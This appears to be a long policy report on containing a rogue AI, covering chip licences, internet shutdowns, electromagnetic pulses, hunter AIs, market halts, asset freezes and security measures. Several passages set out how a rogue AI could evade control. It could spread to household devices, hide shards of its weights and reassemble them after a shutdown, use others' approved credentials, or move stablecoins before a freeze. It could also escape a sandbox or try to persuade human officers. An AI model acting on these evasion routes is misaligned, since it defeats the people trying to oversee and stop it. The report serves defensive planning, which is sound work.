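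Petrie designed his chips to resist a secret project with about $1 billion and expert engineers. He treats a state that possesses the chips as a harder opponent, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against tampering by states as an open problem. Chips made before licensing began would also keep working. In Petrie's basic design, a licence applies to a chip, whatever model runs on it. A thief running a stolen model on licensed chips rented under a false name would therefore keep receiving renewals. If the authority refused renewals, it would also stop any fallback model on the same chips. Petrie suggests that later versions could authorise only particular models, which would help with both problems.

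Copies of a model on ordinary computers are the hardest to shut down. The licences CNAS proposes would apply mainly to data-centre chips, and no operator can switch off a million laptops. Frontier models are harder to spread this way because they don't fit on a laptop and would run slowly if split across many home machines. A smaller model might still do a lot of damage.

Responders would need to find out where the model is running. A program on a laptop may only be sending requests to a model in a data centre, in which case the developer can stop every copy by blocking the accounts they use or withdrawing the model. If the weights are on the laptops themselves, only the credentials layer still works. Banks, email providers and cloud companies can close the copies' accounts, which limits what the copies can do but leaves them running. Removing them requires cleaning each machine, as with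 other malicious software, and a cleaned machine can be reinfected as long as other infected machines can reach it.

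## Cutting internet connections, and other measures of last resort

If copies of a rogue system are running on machines that nobody can find or switch off, responders could still try to cut the connections between those machines. The copies would keep running, but it would be much harder for them to spread, coordinate or use stolen passwords on other people's computers. But hospitals, banks and the responders themselves use the same connections.

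*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do about a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and that poses an imminent threat to humanity or to the survival of the US government. It considers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach, which excludes isolating parts of a network or cutting the power to particular data centres. The three options it assesses are shutting down the internet, destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and sending specialised AI against the rogue one.

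### What a shutdown could act on

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks run separately by telephone companies, cloud companies, universities and others. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to one another which addresses they can reach. When a network withdraws an announcement, the others stop sending traffic to those addresses, even though the cables and computers still work. The biggest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, can reach the whole internet through agreements to exchange traffic with one another for free. If they all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable.

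The domain name system (DNS) is a directory that turns the name of a website into a numerical address. It has 13 root servers at the top of its hierarchy, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Closing them would not cut any connections, and names would keep working for a while because many other servers store the answers they have received.

Both systems run on physical links, including submarine cables, satellites and exchange points (the buildings where networks connect to one another). There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables.

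| Target | Who controls it | What would stop | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Network operators, above all the Tier 1 providers | Most traffic between networks | Traffic inside each network and over private links |
| Domain names | 12 organisations that run the root servers | Most searches for a service by name, after about a day | Anything that uses numerical addresses |
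| Physical links | Owners of cables, satellites and exchange points | High-capacity traffic between regions | Local traffic, and whatever finds another path |

Vermeer thinks the domain name system (DNS) would be the easiest target for the US government. Nine of the 12 root server operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But DNS, which he calls "a solution to a human problem", is also the least useful target, because an AI system can store numerical addresses instead of looking up names.

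An attack on routing would do more, but the government would need control of nearly all the Tier 1 providers at once. Nobody publishes an official list of them, and Vermeer thinks most are based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect a withdrawal of routes that large and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI could also set up new routes through smaller networks.

Physical disconnection would be the most thorough method, but Vermeer considers it impossible to complete in any useful time. It would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and companies have built many private links that bypass the internet exchange points. He thinks shutting down the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic.

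Cutting the fast routes might help, because copying a large model takes far more capacity than sending it instructions. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can move them in about 13 minutes, while a link that carries 10 megabits a second needs more than nine days. A one-megabyte instruction takes less than a second even on the slow link. Losing the fast routes would therefore hinder spread much more than coordination. It wouldn't necessarily stop either, since a system that split the file across 100 slow links could move it in just over two hours.

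### Egypt in 2011 and Iran in 2026

Governments have shut down the internet in individual countries. Late on 27 January 2011, during mass protests, Egyptian providers withdrew their routes. About 2,500 of Egypt's 2,928 visible blocks of addresses disappeared within 20 minutes, according to Lantern, a site that summarises research on censorship. Scientific American reported that the main providers went down about three minutes apart, which suggested that somebody was phoning them one by one. The provider that served the stock exchange stayed online.

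Iran has shut down its internet twice in 2026. On 8 January, traffic fell by nearly 90% in half an hour and reached almost zero two and a quarter hours after the decline began, according to Cloudflare's *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown*. That shutdown lasted until late January. The next one began on 28 February, within hours of American and Israeli air strikes, and lasted until 26 May.

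| | Egypt, 2011 | Iran, February to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | About 20 minutes for most routes | Traffic fell sharply on the first day |
| Completeness | 176 blocks of addresses still visible | Traffic well under 1% of normal |
| Duration | Just over five days | About 88 days |
| Estimated cost | $90 million, or $18 million a day | $3.3 billion, or about $37 million a day |

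The traffic figure for Iran comes from Cloudflare (2026). The cost, reported by Independent Persian, covers direct losses as estimated by NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access. The Egyptian estimate comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and counts only the blocked services. The OECD warned that the long-term damage could be greater, as Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reported. The two cost estimates are therefore hard to compare.

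The cost of a shutdown probably also rises faster than its length. Iran's communications minister said in January that the average internet-based business could survive about 20 days offline, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*.

The OECD estimated that the blocked services made up 3% to 4% of Egypt's economic output. The same share of an American economy of about $30 trillion a year would be roughly $3 billion a day. That figure is almost certainly too low, since American life depends far more on the internet now than Egyptian life did in 2011, but it gives a minimum for K, the cost of acting, in the rule for acting on weak evidence.

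### Would a national shutdown contain an AI system?

Egypt made itself unreachable by withdrawing its routes. Iran used a different method in 2026. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, found that 80% to 88% of the country's address blocks remained announced to the world while equipment at the border silently discarded the traffic. This method lets the government allow chosen users through and block everyone else. Iran also has a domestic network that can run without the outside world. It carries government websites, banks, shops and some health services, according to Filterwatch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026).

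This arrangement suits a government that wants to silence protesters and still collect taxes, but it has serious gaps as a way to contain a rogue AI. Copies of the AI inside the country could keep communicating over the domestic network. Some Iranian services also stayed reachable from abroad because they connected through foreign networks that bypassed the border equipment. An AI system trying to escape may need only one open link, so blocking 99% of traffic, which is enough for a censor, may not contain it.

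Responders could also have trouble telling whether a shutdown had worked. During Iran's shutdown, anyone watching only the route announcements would have seen little change in the country's main address space. After the connections came back, internet-wide scans counted about 3.3 million Iranian computers, compared with the usual 935,000 or so. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the excess to a device at the border that was sending false replies for addresses with no computer behind them. These replies only confused some statistics, but a rogue AI that controlled such a device could make an isolated network look connected, or hide a working connection among millions of false ones.

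### Why Iran can do what the United States cannot

Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through the state telecommunications company. A research network provides a smaller, separate connection (Madory, 2026, *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*). A government that controls two gateways can close them with a couple of orders. In Egypt, most people and businesses depended on four big providers.

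The United States has no equivalent. Its international traffic leaves through many cables, and private companies own most of them. Vermeer thinks that if the government could control every American Tier 1 provider, it might be able to cut the country off from the rest of the world. But many data centres would still be inside the isolated network, along with any copies of the rogue system they contained.

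Iran also had years to prepare. It was already building its domestic network in 2012, and in 2019 it still used a mix of methods, withdrawing some networks' routes and blocking other networks' traffic. An American president who first considered a shutdown during an emergency would have none of this ready.

The US president has some legal authority to shut down communications networks. Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States can close any facility for wire communication, or have a government department take control of it. Congress added this power in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. For radio, proclaiming a national emergency or public disaster is enough. No president has used the wire power to shut down the internet, so nobody knows how broadly the courts would interpret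 it.

The legal difference between wire and radio would matter in an AI emergency. A rogue system that belongs to no state is hard to describe as a threat of war, unless officials suspect that a foreign government is behind it. A president could therefore more easily justify closing mobile phone masts, which are radio stations, than the fibre-optic cables that connect data centres. But closing the cables would do more to stop a model that runs in a data centre. The Act also gives the president no authority over networks abroad.

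In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of the most critical systems to take protective measures, for 30 days at a time. Critics called this an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that the power was narrower than the one in the Communications Act of 1934, which seems right. The Senate never voted on the bill.

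When Egypt went offline the following January, LWN's *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (2011) predicted that American politicians would take it as support for the kill switch idea. Instead, the sponsors introduced a new version in February 2011 stating that neither the president nor any other official could shut down the internet. That bill failed too, and the 1934 Act remains in force.

### Isolating something smaller

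Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, has since declared the internet shutdowns a failure. Kleine Zeitung's *Iranischer Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert* quotes him comparing the internet to a motorway and asking whether police should close the whole road or stop the one car that breaks the rules. He was talking about protests and war, and he didn't explain how to stop individual offenders, but the comparison fits a rogue AI whose location is known.

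A data centre's operator can cut it off from the internet by having staff disable or unplug its limited number of fibre connections. Staff also have to find less obvious connections, such as backup lines and the separate network that engineers use to manage the machines from home. The model may keep running inside, which preserves evidence, and the disconnection affects only the customers in that building.

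A cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company runs as a unit. The company can isolate a region on its own authority, but many customers set up their software to restart in another region if theirs fails. A rogue system could set itself up the same way, so the company would have to stop data from leaving the region before it shut anything down, and check whether copies already existed elsewhere.

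Responders who can't find the AI could isolate its likely victims. A water company that disconnects its control systems from the internet is safer from a remote attack, whoever is behind it. The company then needs enough staff on site to run the plant by hand, since suppliers can no longer repair equipment remotely. Disconnecting fails if the attacker is already inside those systems.

Gruetzemacher draws a similar conclusion from Vermeer's findings. He accepts that a complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult, but argues that partial disruption can still hamper an AI system, even if it keeps spreading elsewhere. He wants governments to prepare ways to split national networks into segments. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) describes field reports that authorities made smaller cuts before the nationwide blackout, stopping service at individual providers' sites and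 mobile phone masts without causing a visible fall in national traffic.

Reconnecting is dangerous at every scale. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of its weights on thousands of household devices, together with a small program that reads the news. When the program finds reports that governments are lifting the restrictions, it reassembles the model. Splitting the weights this way would be slow and awkward, and the system would need access to all those devices, so it would take a very capable adversary. Responders could guard against it by reconnecting one segment at a time and watching each for a while before opening the next.

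### How responders would work without the internet

The most serious objection to any large shutdown is that it hampers the people trying to stop the AI. Vermeer points out that cutting connections only contains a rogue AI, and that people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. A shutdown in July would have greatly slowed OpenAI and Hugging Face in comparing the evidence that identified the attacker.

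Disconnection can hamper the people responding to an emergency. In October 2021, a faulty command took Facebook's data centres off the internet for about six hours. Engineers lost many of their internal tools, and some had to go to the data centres in person to repair the fault. If governments had adopted chips with licences that must be renewed regularly, a long shutdown would block renewal and stop the defenders' chips along with the rogue system's.

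One answer is to give responders a separate network. The United States has FirstNet, a mobile network for the emergency services, which has its own central equipment but shares masts and cables with AT&T's commercial network. FirstNet would help if the public network were congested, but much less if somebody switched off those cables. Long-distance radio is more independent, but far too slow to move log files. Iran's domestic network is a much larger example, but Madory reports that it suffered extended disruptions during the January shutdown.

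Another answer is to copy Iran's method of discarding most traffic while letting approved users through. Responders could then keep working over ordinary cables, but unapproved users can get access too. Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* describes the Iranian government cracking down on people who shared their permitted access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were good at finding and using other people's credentials, and a rogue AI would surely look for an approved account.

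Rehearsals would make both answers more credible. A hospital that disconnects from the internet for an hour may learn that its telephones and door locks depend on it too, and can fix that before an emergency. A cloud company can find out how long it takes to isolate a region and whether its engineers can still access it afterwards.

Preparing for shutdowns also carries a political risk. Madory and a colleague at the digital rights group Access Now argued in 2022 that measures which make shutdowns cheaper also make them more tempting for embattled leaders. Gruetzemacher relies on the same effect, because he wants leaders to be willing to act against a rogue AI. Both are right, so it matters whether the preparations are made at individual facilities or at the national border. Equipping a power station or a data centre to disconnect itself gives a government little new power over its citizens,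 while a border filter that lets only approved users through would give it far more. The filter would also do less to contain an AI system that was already inside the country.

### Electromagnetic pulses

A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires on the ground. The pulse could disable electronics over a large area without blast damage. Vermeer considers whether the United States could use such pulses to destroy the computers a rogue AI runs on.

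The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal walls cuts the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. Only setting off a real pulse would show how much equipment survives. Power lines are more vulnerable, so the attack might damage the grid more than the chips.

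It would also take many warheads, because one explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. They could not all go off at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses. To other nuclear powers, the explosions would look exactly like a first strike, and they might retaliate.

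Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option, and his reasons make it seem very unlikely to be one. If responders know which data centres the AI is using, they can cut the power there with far less harm. Otherwise, they would have to cripple much of the world's electricity supply in the hope of hitting the right machines, and an AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover sooner than people did.

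### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer is somewhat more hopeful about specialised AI tools, although nobody has built one for this purpose. He describes two. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue system and delete them.

Both would have to break into computers and survive there against a capable opponent. The vermin would also have to change themselves to suit each new environment. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch so that people could remove the programs afterwards, rather than be left with another uncontrolled program. But the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

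The hunter poses a similar dilemma. It may need to be as unrestricted as the rogue AI to defeat it, but then its makers might lose control of it too. Vermeer suggests that more computing power could make up for tighter restrictions, since the hunter could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from stolen machines. The hunter would lose this advantage if responders had already shut those data centres down, or if the rogue AI had seized them.

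Vermeer proposes using such hunter tools before an internet shutdown, which would then limit the movement of any surviving copies. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, thinks responders should instead cut off computing and networks first, because that works faster, and then send in the hunter to remove the remaining copies. His order seems safer, since a hunter confined to an isolated network can do less damage if it goes wrong. But people would have to install it on each network segment before closing the connections, or carry it in by hand afterwards.

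## Halting markets and freezing money

Cutting off a rogue system's money can do far less collateral damage than cutting a country's internet connections, because a bank can freeze one account and leave the rest open. Financial companies and regulators also have decades of practice in stopping trades and payments quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices collapse, which would help if AI agents unintentionally set off a crash. Banks and governments freeze the money of thieves and hostile states, which would help if a rogue AI were paying for servers or human helpers. Nobody built these tools for AI, so we can only infer how well they would work against a rogue system from how they have worked on people and ordinary software.

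### How a stock market halts itself

The American market-wide circuit breaker stops all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. A 7% fall before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

On Friday 13 March 2020 the S&P 500 closed at about 2,711. People's Pundit Daily's *Futures Indicate Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Could Halt Trading* (2020) lists the resulting thresholds for halting trading on Monday as 2,521.24, 2,358.58 and 2,168.81. The market opened at 9:30 a.m. on Monday, and the index crossed the first threshold within one second. Trading stopped until 9:45:01. The index later fell to about 2,381, about 22 points above the second threshold, and finished the day down 12%.

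These times come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with several large trading firms. According to the report, a computer checks the index every second and alerts the exchanges. On that day, they halted more than 9,000 securities. The main futures exchange, CME, didn't receive the automatic alerts, so its staff listened to a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays across the four halts of March 2020.

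Exchanges also limit how far the price of a single share can move. They set a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes, extending 5% either way for most large companies. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

### The flash crash of 2010

Regulators introduced the limits on single shares after the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Share indices were already down more than 4% that day when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4 billion. The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly sold them on to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The indices fell another 5% to 6% within minutes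 and then rebounded, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

By 2:45 p.m. buy orders for these futures had shrunk to 1% of their size earlier in the day, according to the CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices steadied when trading resumed. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with starting the recovery. The company is judging its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim, because prices began to recover while the selling program was still running. The program ran until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

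The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip that afternoon. It then followed the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9%, short of the first threshold of 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have tripped it that late in the day, because the rules allowed no first-level halt after 2:30 p.m. About one security in seven fell by 10% or more from its 2:40 p.m. price, and some traded for a penny.

Exchanges have had to adjust the thresholds repeatedly. In 1988 they chose fixed numbers of points, which then equaled falls of 12% and 19%. The market rose so much that by October 1997 a 7% fall was enough to close it for the day, which most people thought was an overreaction. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 10%, found in 2010 that this was too high, and settled on 7%. Whoever sets the first threshold for AI agents will probably get it wrong too, and will have no comparable record to learn from.

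### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A market-wide halt does not help when one firm's software fails and the index barely moves. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million this way. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old program, unused for years, which could no longer detect when it had completed an order. That morning's orders activated the program, and it generated millions of its own orders from 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the system ran.

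Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, but nobody had set these up as alerts or acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff could see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't automatically stop anything. Engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began running the old program too.

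The SEC concluded that Knight's engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. OpenAI's on-call staff had a similar problem on 27 June 2026. OpenAI now allows 30 minutes for ruling out a severe alert, which is two-thirds as long as the whole Knight incident. A limit on an agent that can spend money would therefore have to work without waiting for a person.

The US market access rule already required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The rule doesn't explicitly require a firm to be able to cancel all its orders at once, but the European Union's rules on algorithmic trading require "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's outstanding orders on every exchange it uses.

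Knight's staff could have cut the loss by cancelling orders and stopping the server from sending new ones, though this would not have undone the trades already made. Developers could similarly cap what an AI agent may spend or send in a minute. A separate program that the agent can't alter would have to enforce the cap.

### Can an approaching halt make selling worse?

Between 1988 and the start of 2020, the market-wide breaker tripped on only one day. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, it tripped on four days in a ten-day period. The MWCB Working Group found that prices jumped around less after each halt, and that every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. But on all four days the index later fell below the level that had triggered the halt, as many traders still wanted to sell after having time to think.

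An approaching halt may also encourage selling. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "magnet effect". Investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt try to sell before it. Their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives other investors the same reason to sell early. In the paper's data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, prices swung more and trading grew heavier as the market neared a threshold.

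China may have seen an extreme case. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker with a 5% threshold, which tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

The exchanges disagree. Their report finds no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%, and the World Federation of Exchanges, their trade body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts of March 2020. The report relies heavily on prices continuing to fall after trading resumed, which reveals little about why people were selling beforehand. The evidence from Chen and colleagues also has a weakness, since a market that has just fallen 6% would be turbulent even without a breaker. Under the current limits on single shares, the S&P 500 had fallen 6% on only five days by March 2021. On four of those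 days the fall reached 7%, but five days are too few to settle the argument.

The effect could be stronger among AI agents, though this is speculation. Agents built on the same few models might all calculate the same best moment to sell before a halt, and they would act much faster than human investors. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the study, recommends that regulators look for direct signs that a market is malfunctioning, as well as a fall in prices. The disappearance of buy orders in 2010 was one such sign, and a trigger based on it would be harder to anticipate than a published percentage.

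### Trading agents that behave alike

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that financial firms using similar AI models might make the same mistakes at the same time. It also described how a trading model could learn that it profits from market stress and act to make that stress more likely. Such a model would fall between Gruetzemacher's two categories. It isn't trying to escape human control, so an escalation ladder seems excessive, but it could adapt to a circuit breaker and perhaps profit from setting one off.

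Regulators may not know that AI agents are involved in a crash. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, reported in October 2025 that many national authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. A market-wide halt works whatever caused the crash, so regulators don't need to know about the agents for the first 15 minutes. But when trading resumes, the same agents will come back with the same instructions unless somebody has identified them and told their owners to switch them off. An exchange could require firms to label orders from AI agents, and could then readmit those orders last.

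### How a rogue AI could hold money

Market halts would hardly trouble a rogue AI that only wants to pay its bills. To stop that, responders need to find its money.

The simplest source of money is an account that a person has already let the system use. People give agents card details and passwords for payment services, and in April 2025 Visa and Mastercard each announced systems that let agents pay on a customer's behalf. The bank checked the customer's identity when she opened the account and screens her payments for fraud, but a payment for rented servers may look just like one she would make herself. An agent could also use a stolen password to pay from someone else's account. Once somebody notices the misuse, though, the bank can block the card in minutes.

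An AI system could make larger payments through a company's account. Registering a company can take little proof of identity, but a bank normally has to identify the people who own or control it before opening an account. To pass this check, the AI system would need an accomplice, someone it had deceived, or convincing forged documents. It would also need to pay its human helpers, most of whom would have bank accounts under their real names. Investigators can question these people, who may not have realised they were working for an AI system.

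Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without an identity check. A wallet is essentially a secret number, called a key, and a public address derived from it. Any computer can generate the pair, and whoever has the key controls the money. Regulated exchanges check identity when someone uses them to convert the money into dollars. A rogue AI could avoid that check by buying only from sellers that accept cryptocurrency, including some companies that rent out servers.

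### Who can freeze what

| Form of money | Where identity checks apply | Who can freeze it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's bank account or card | When the user opens the account | The bank; the card network can block payments | The payments look like the user's own |
| A company's bank account | When the bank accepts the company as a customer | The bank, often on official orders | Accomplices and forged documents |
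| Stablecoins | At exchanges, and when the issuer redeems them | The issuer | The holder can swap them for something else first |
| Bitcoin, ether and similar currencies | At exchanges | Nobody, unless the money reaches an exchange or another company that holds it | No issuer exists |

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to keep it worth a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block any address from moving the coins they issue. The GENIUS Act, which became American law in July 2025, requires issuers to be able to block addresses when they receive a lawful order.

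Freezing a stablecoin can be slow. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, described a case in 2025 in which 44 minutes passed between Tether's first step towards a freeze and the freeze itself. The first step was visible on the public record of transactions, so a program watching for it could have moved the money in time. A rogue AI could easily run such a program.

Sanctions bind everyone under a country's jurisdiction, so they reach further than any one company's decision. But American sanctions law may not cover a rogue AI. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs, which nobody could control, were not property that the Treasury could block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March.

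That ruling concerned software that runs automatically, and no court has considered a rogue AI. But the statute behind most American sanctions applies to property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and an AI system that has escaped from a Californian company is neither a foreign country nor a foreign person. The Treasury would have a much stronger case against foreign accomplices or front companies. Congress could also amend the statute to cover assets that an AI system controls, preferably before an emergency.

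### How much money freezes recover

Large thefts are the nearest comparison, because thieves also try to move money faster than banks and officials can react. In February 2016, thieves used stolen credentials to ask the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to move $951 million out of the account of Bangladesh's central bank. The New York bank blocked most of the requests, but $101 million went through. About $20 million of that went to Sri Lanka and was returned after a bank questioned a misspelled name. The other $81 million went to a bank in Manila. Bangladesh's request to stop the payments arrived on a public holiday, and the thieves withdrew most of the money the next day. Bangladesh had recovered about $15 million of the $81 million by the end of the year.

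Authorities do better with ordinary fraud. An FBI team contacts banks when victims report fraudulent transfers, and in 2024 it froze about two-thirds of the money in the cases it pursued. This works only if victims report quickly, so the rate for fraud as a whole is certainly lower.

Attempts to freeze cryptocurrency that has no issuer have been much less successful. On 21 February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, nearly all of it in ether. Other cryptocurrency companies helped freeze about $43 million within a day. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4% of the stolen money was frozen, although investigators could still trace more than two-thirds of it.

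Even a recovery rate as good as the FBI's might leave a rogue AI with enough money to run for years. If a system stole $50 million and responders froze two-thirds of it, the system would still have $16.7 million. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, running one copy of a large model on 64 chips costs about $4,600 a day, so the money would last almost ten years. A thousand copies would spend it in less than four days. Freezing money is therefore much better at limiting a system's growth than at shutting it down.

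Responders can also use payments to find the system. If an account pays a cloud company every day, investigators can ask that company which servers the payments cover. They may learn more by watching the account for a few hours than by freezing it at once, which would alert the system and could prompt it to move. The servers are a more valuable target than the money, because a system without computing power can't spend what it has left. Watching is risky if the system is about to make a large purchase, so banks and cloud companies would need to agree beforehand who decides when to freeze the account.

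### Stopping all payments

A government that couldn't find the right accounts could in theory stop everyone's payments. The United States came close to this in 1933. By early March, Americans were withdrawing cash and gold so fast that most states had closed or restricted their banks. President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank from 6 March, and Congress confirmed his authority three days later. Officials let the banks they judged sound reopen in stages from 13 March. In the meantime, people got by on cash, shop credit and locally printed substitutes for money. By the end of the month, they had redeposited about two-thirds of the cash they had hoarded.

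The reopening is a useful model for responders because officials restored the banks in stages and kept the doubtful ones closed. The closure is a poor guide to how much harm a halt would do now, because far more people depend on electronic payments. On 1 June 2018, a faulty switch in one of Visa's data centres disrupted card payments across Europe for about ten hours, and 5.2 million transactions failed. That was a partial failure of one card network, and people could still use cash or other cards.

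A deliberate halt to all payments would also stop wages, hospital orders and the responders' own purchases. It would do little to a rogue AI that had paid for its servers in advance or held bitcoin. Suppose, with invented figures, that a week's halt cost $200 billion and, if the threat was real, cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss by five percentage points. The halt would then save $50 billion on average, a quarter of its cost, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if officials were certain that the threat was real. If the possible loss were $10 trillion, the average saving would be $500 billion, and the rule for acting on weak evidence would justify a halt once officials put the chance that the threat was real above 40%.

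A halt makes more sense if the rogue AI has broken into the payment system itself and is moving money or altering balances. Every further payment would then mix false balances with real ones and make the records harder to repair. Operators could stop the affected system, compare its records with copies made before the attack and kept where the AI couldn't reach them, and reopen one bank at a time.

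## Securing computer systems before an attack

Most of the measures described so far begin after somebody has noticed a rogue system. How far the system gets before then depends on earlier security work. Patching a flaw or unplugging a cable closes a route completely. Other defences leave the route open but force the system to take more steps, or more conspicuous ones, which gives people more time or a better chance to notice it.

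Suppose an agent needs five steps to get from its sandbox to a rented server, and each step has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm. The agent has a 59% chance of getting out unnoticed. If defenders close the direct route and the agent needs ten steps, its chance falls to 35%. If they also raise the chance of an alarm to 30% per step, the agent's chance falls to 3%. These figures are invented, and the calculation only holds if the alarms are independent and somebody stops the agent after an alarm. The second condition wasn't met at OpenAI on 27 June.

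### Limits that hold for any attacker

Much of today's security works because attackers lack the time or skill to get past it, so it would offer little protection against a system far more capable than the people who designed it. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose relying instead on limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. Some problems take too much computation to solve, some messages contain too little information to decode, and moving physical objects takes time and energy.

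In one illustration, an AI called AIvan tries to read messages between two people, Alice and Bob. At first, AIvan can find keys stored on their computers, so they move the keys offline and shield the equipment against stray radio signals. As AIvan grows more capable, they switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. When they must assume that it can invent new physics, they use a one-time pad.

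A one-time pad is a list of random bits, k, as long as the message, m. Alice sends

c = m ⊕ k,

where ⊕ means flipping each bit of the message that lines up with a 1 in the key. Bob flips the same bits back. For every possible message of that length, exactly one key would have produced c, and all keys are equally likely. AIvan therefore learns nothing from c except the message's length, however clever it is.

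Ordinary encryption gives a weaker guarantee, because nobody has proved that the only way to break it is to try every key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so a machine that tried 10^30 of them a second would need roughly 10^39 years. But a superhuman mathematician might find a shortcut. The one-time pad avoids this risk, but the sender and receiver must share a key as long as all the messages they will ever send, keep it secret and never reuse any part of it. That is practical for a few critical links but not for the whole internet.

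Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their proposal a hypothesis and don't claim that perfect defence is possible. They expect such safeguards to slow an attacker down, increase the computing power it needs and make it easier to catch.

### What a locked-up key leaves open

Suppose a power station's main breaker opens only after its controller has verified the signature on the command. The secret signing key never leaves a sealed device, so an intruder that controls every other computer in the station still cannot copy it. Once three officers have approved a command, the device signs it together with a fresh random number, as in Petrie's chip licences, so an intruder can't reuse an old signature.

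The code that checks the signature may still be wrong. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have forged the certificates that prove a website is genuine, although the mathematics behind them was sound. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw. An intruder could also tamper with the officers' screens so that the officers think they are approving a test. A small screen built into the sealed device would help guard against this.

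The officers themselves may be an AI system's easiest target. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposure, and that designers can require several people to approve an action or split a secret among them. If an AI system has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of three officers, it has a one in a thousand chance of persuading all three. Any officer who refuses may also report the attempt.

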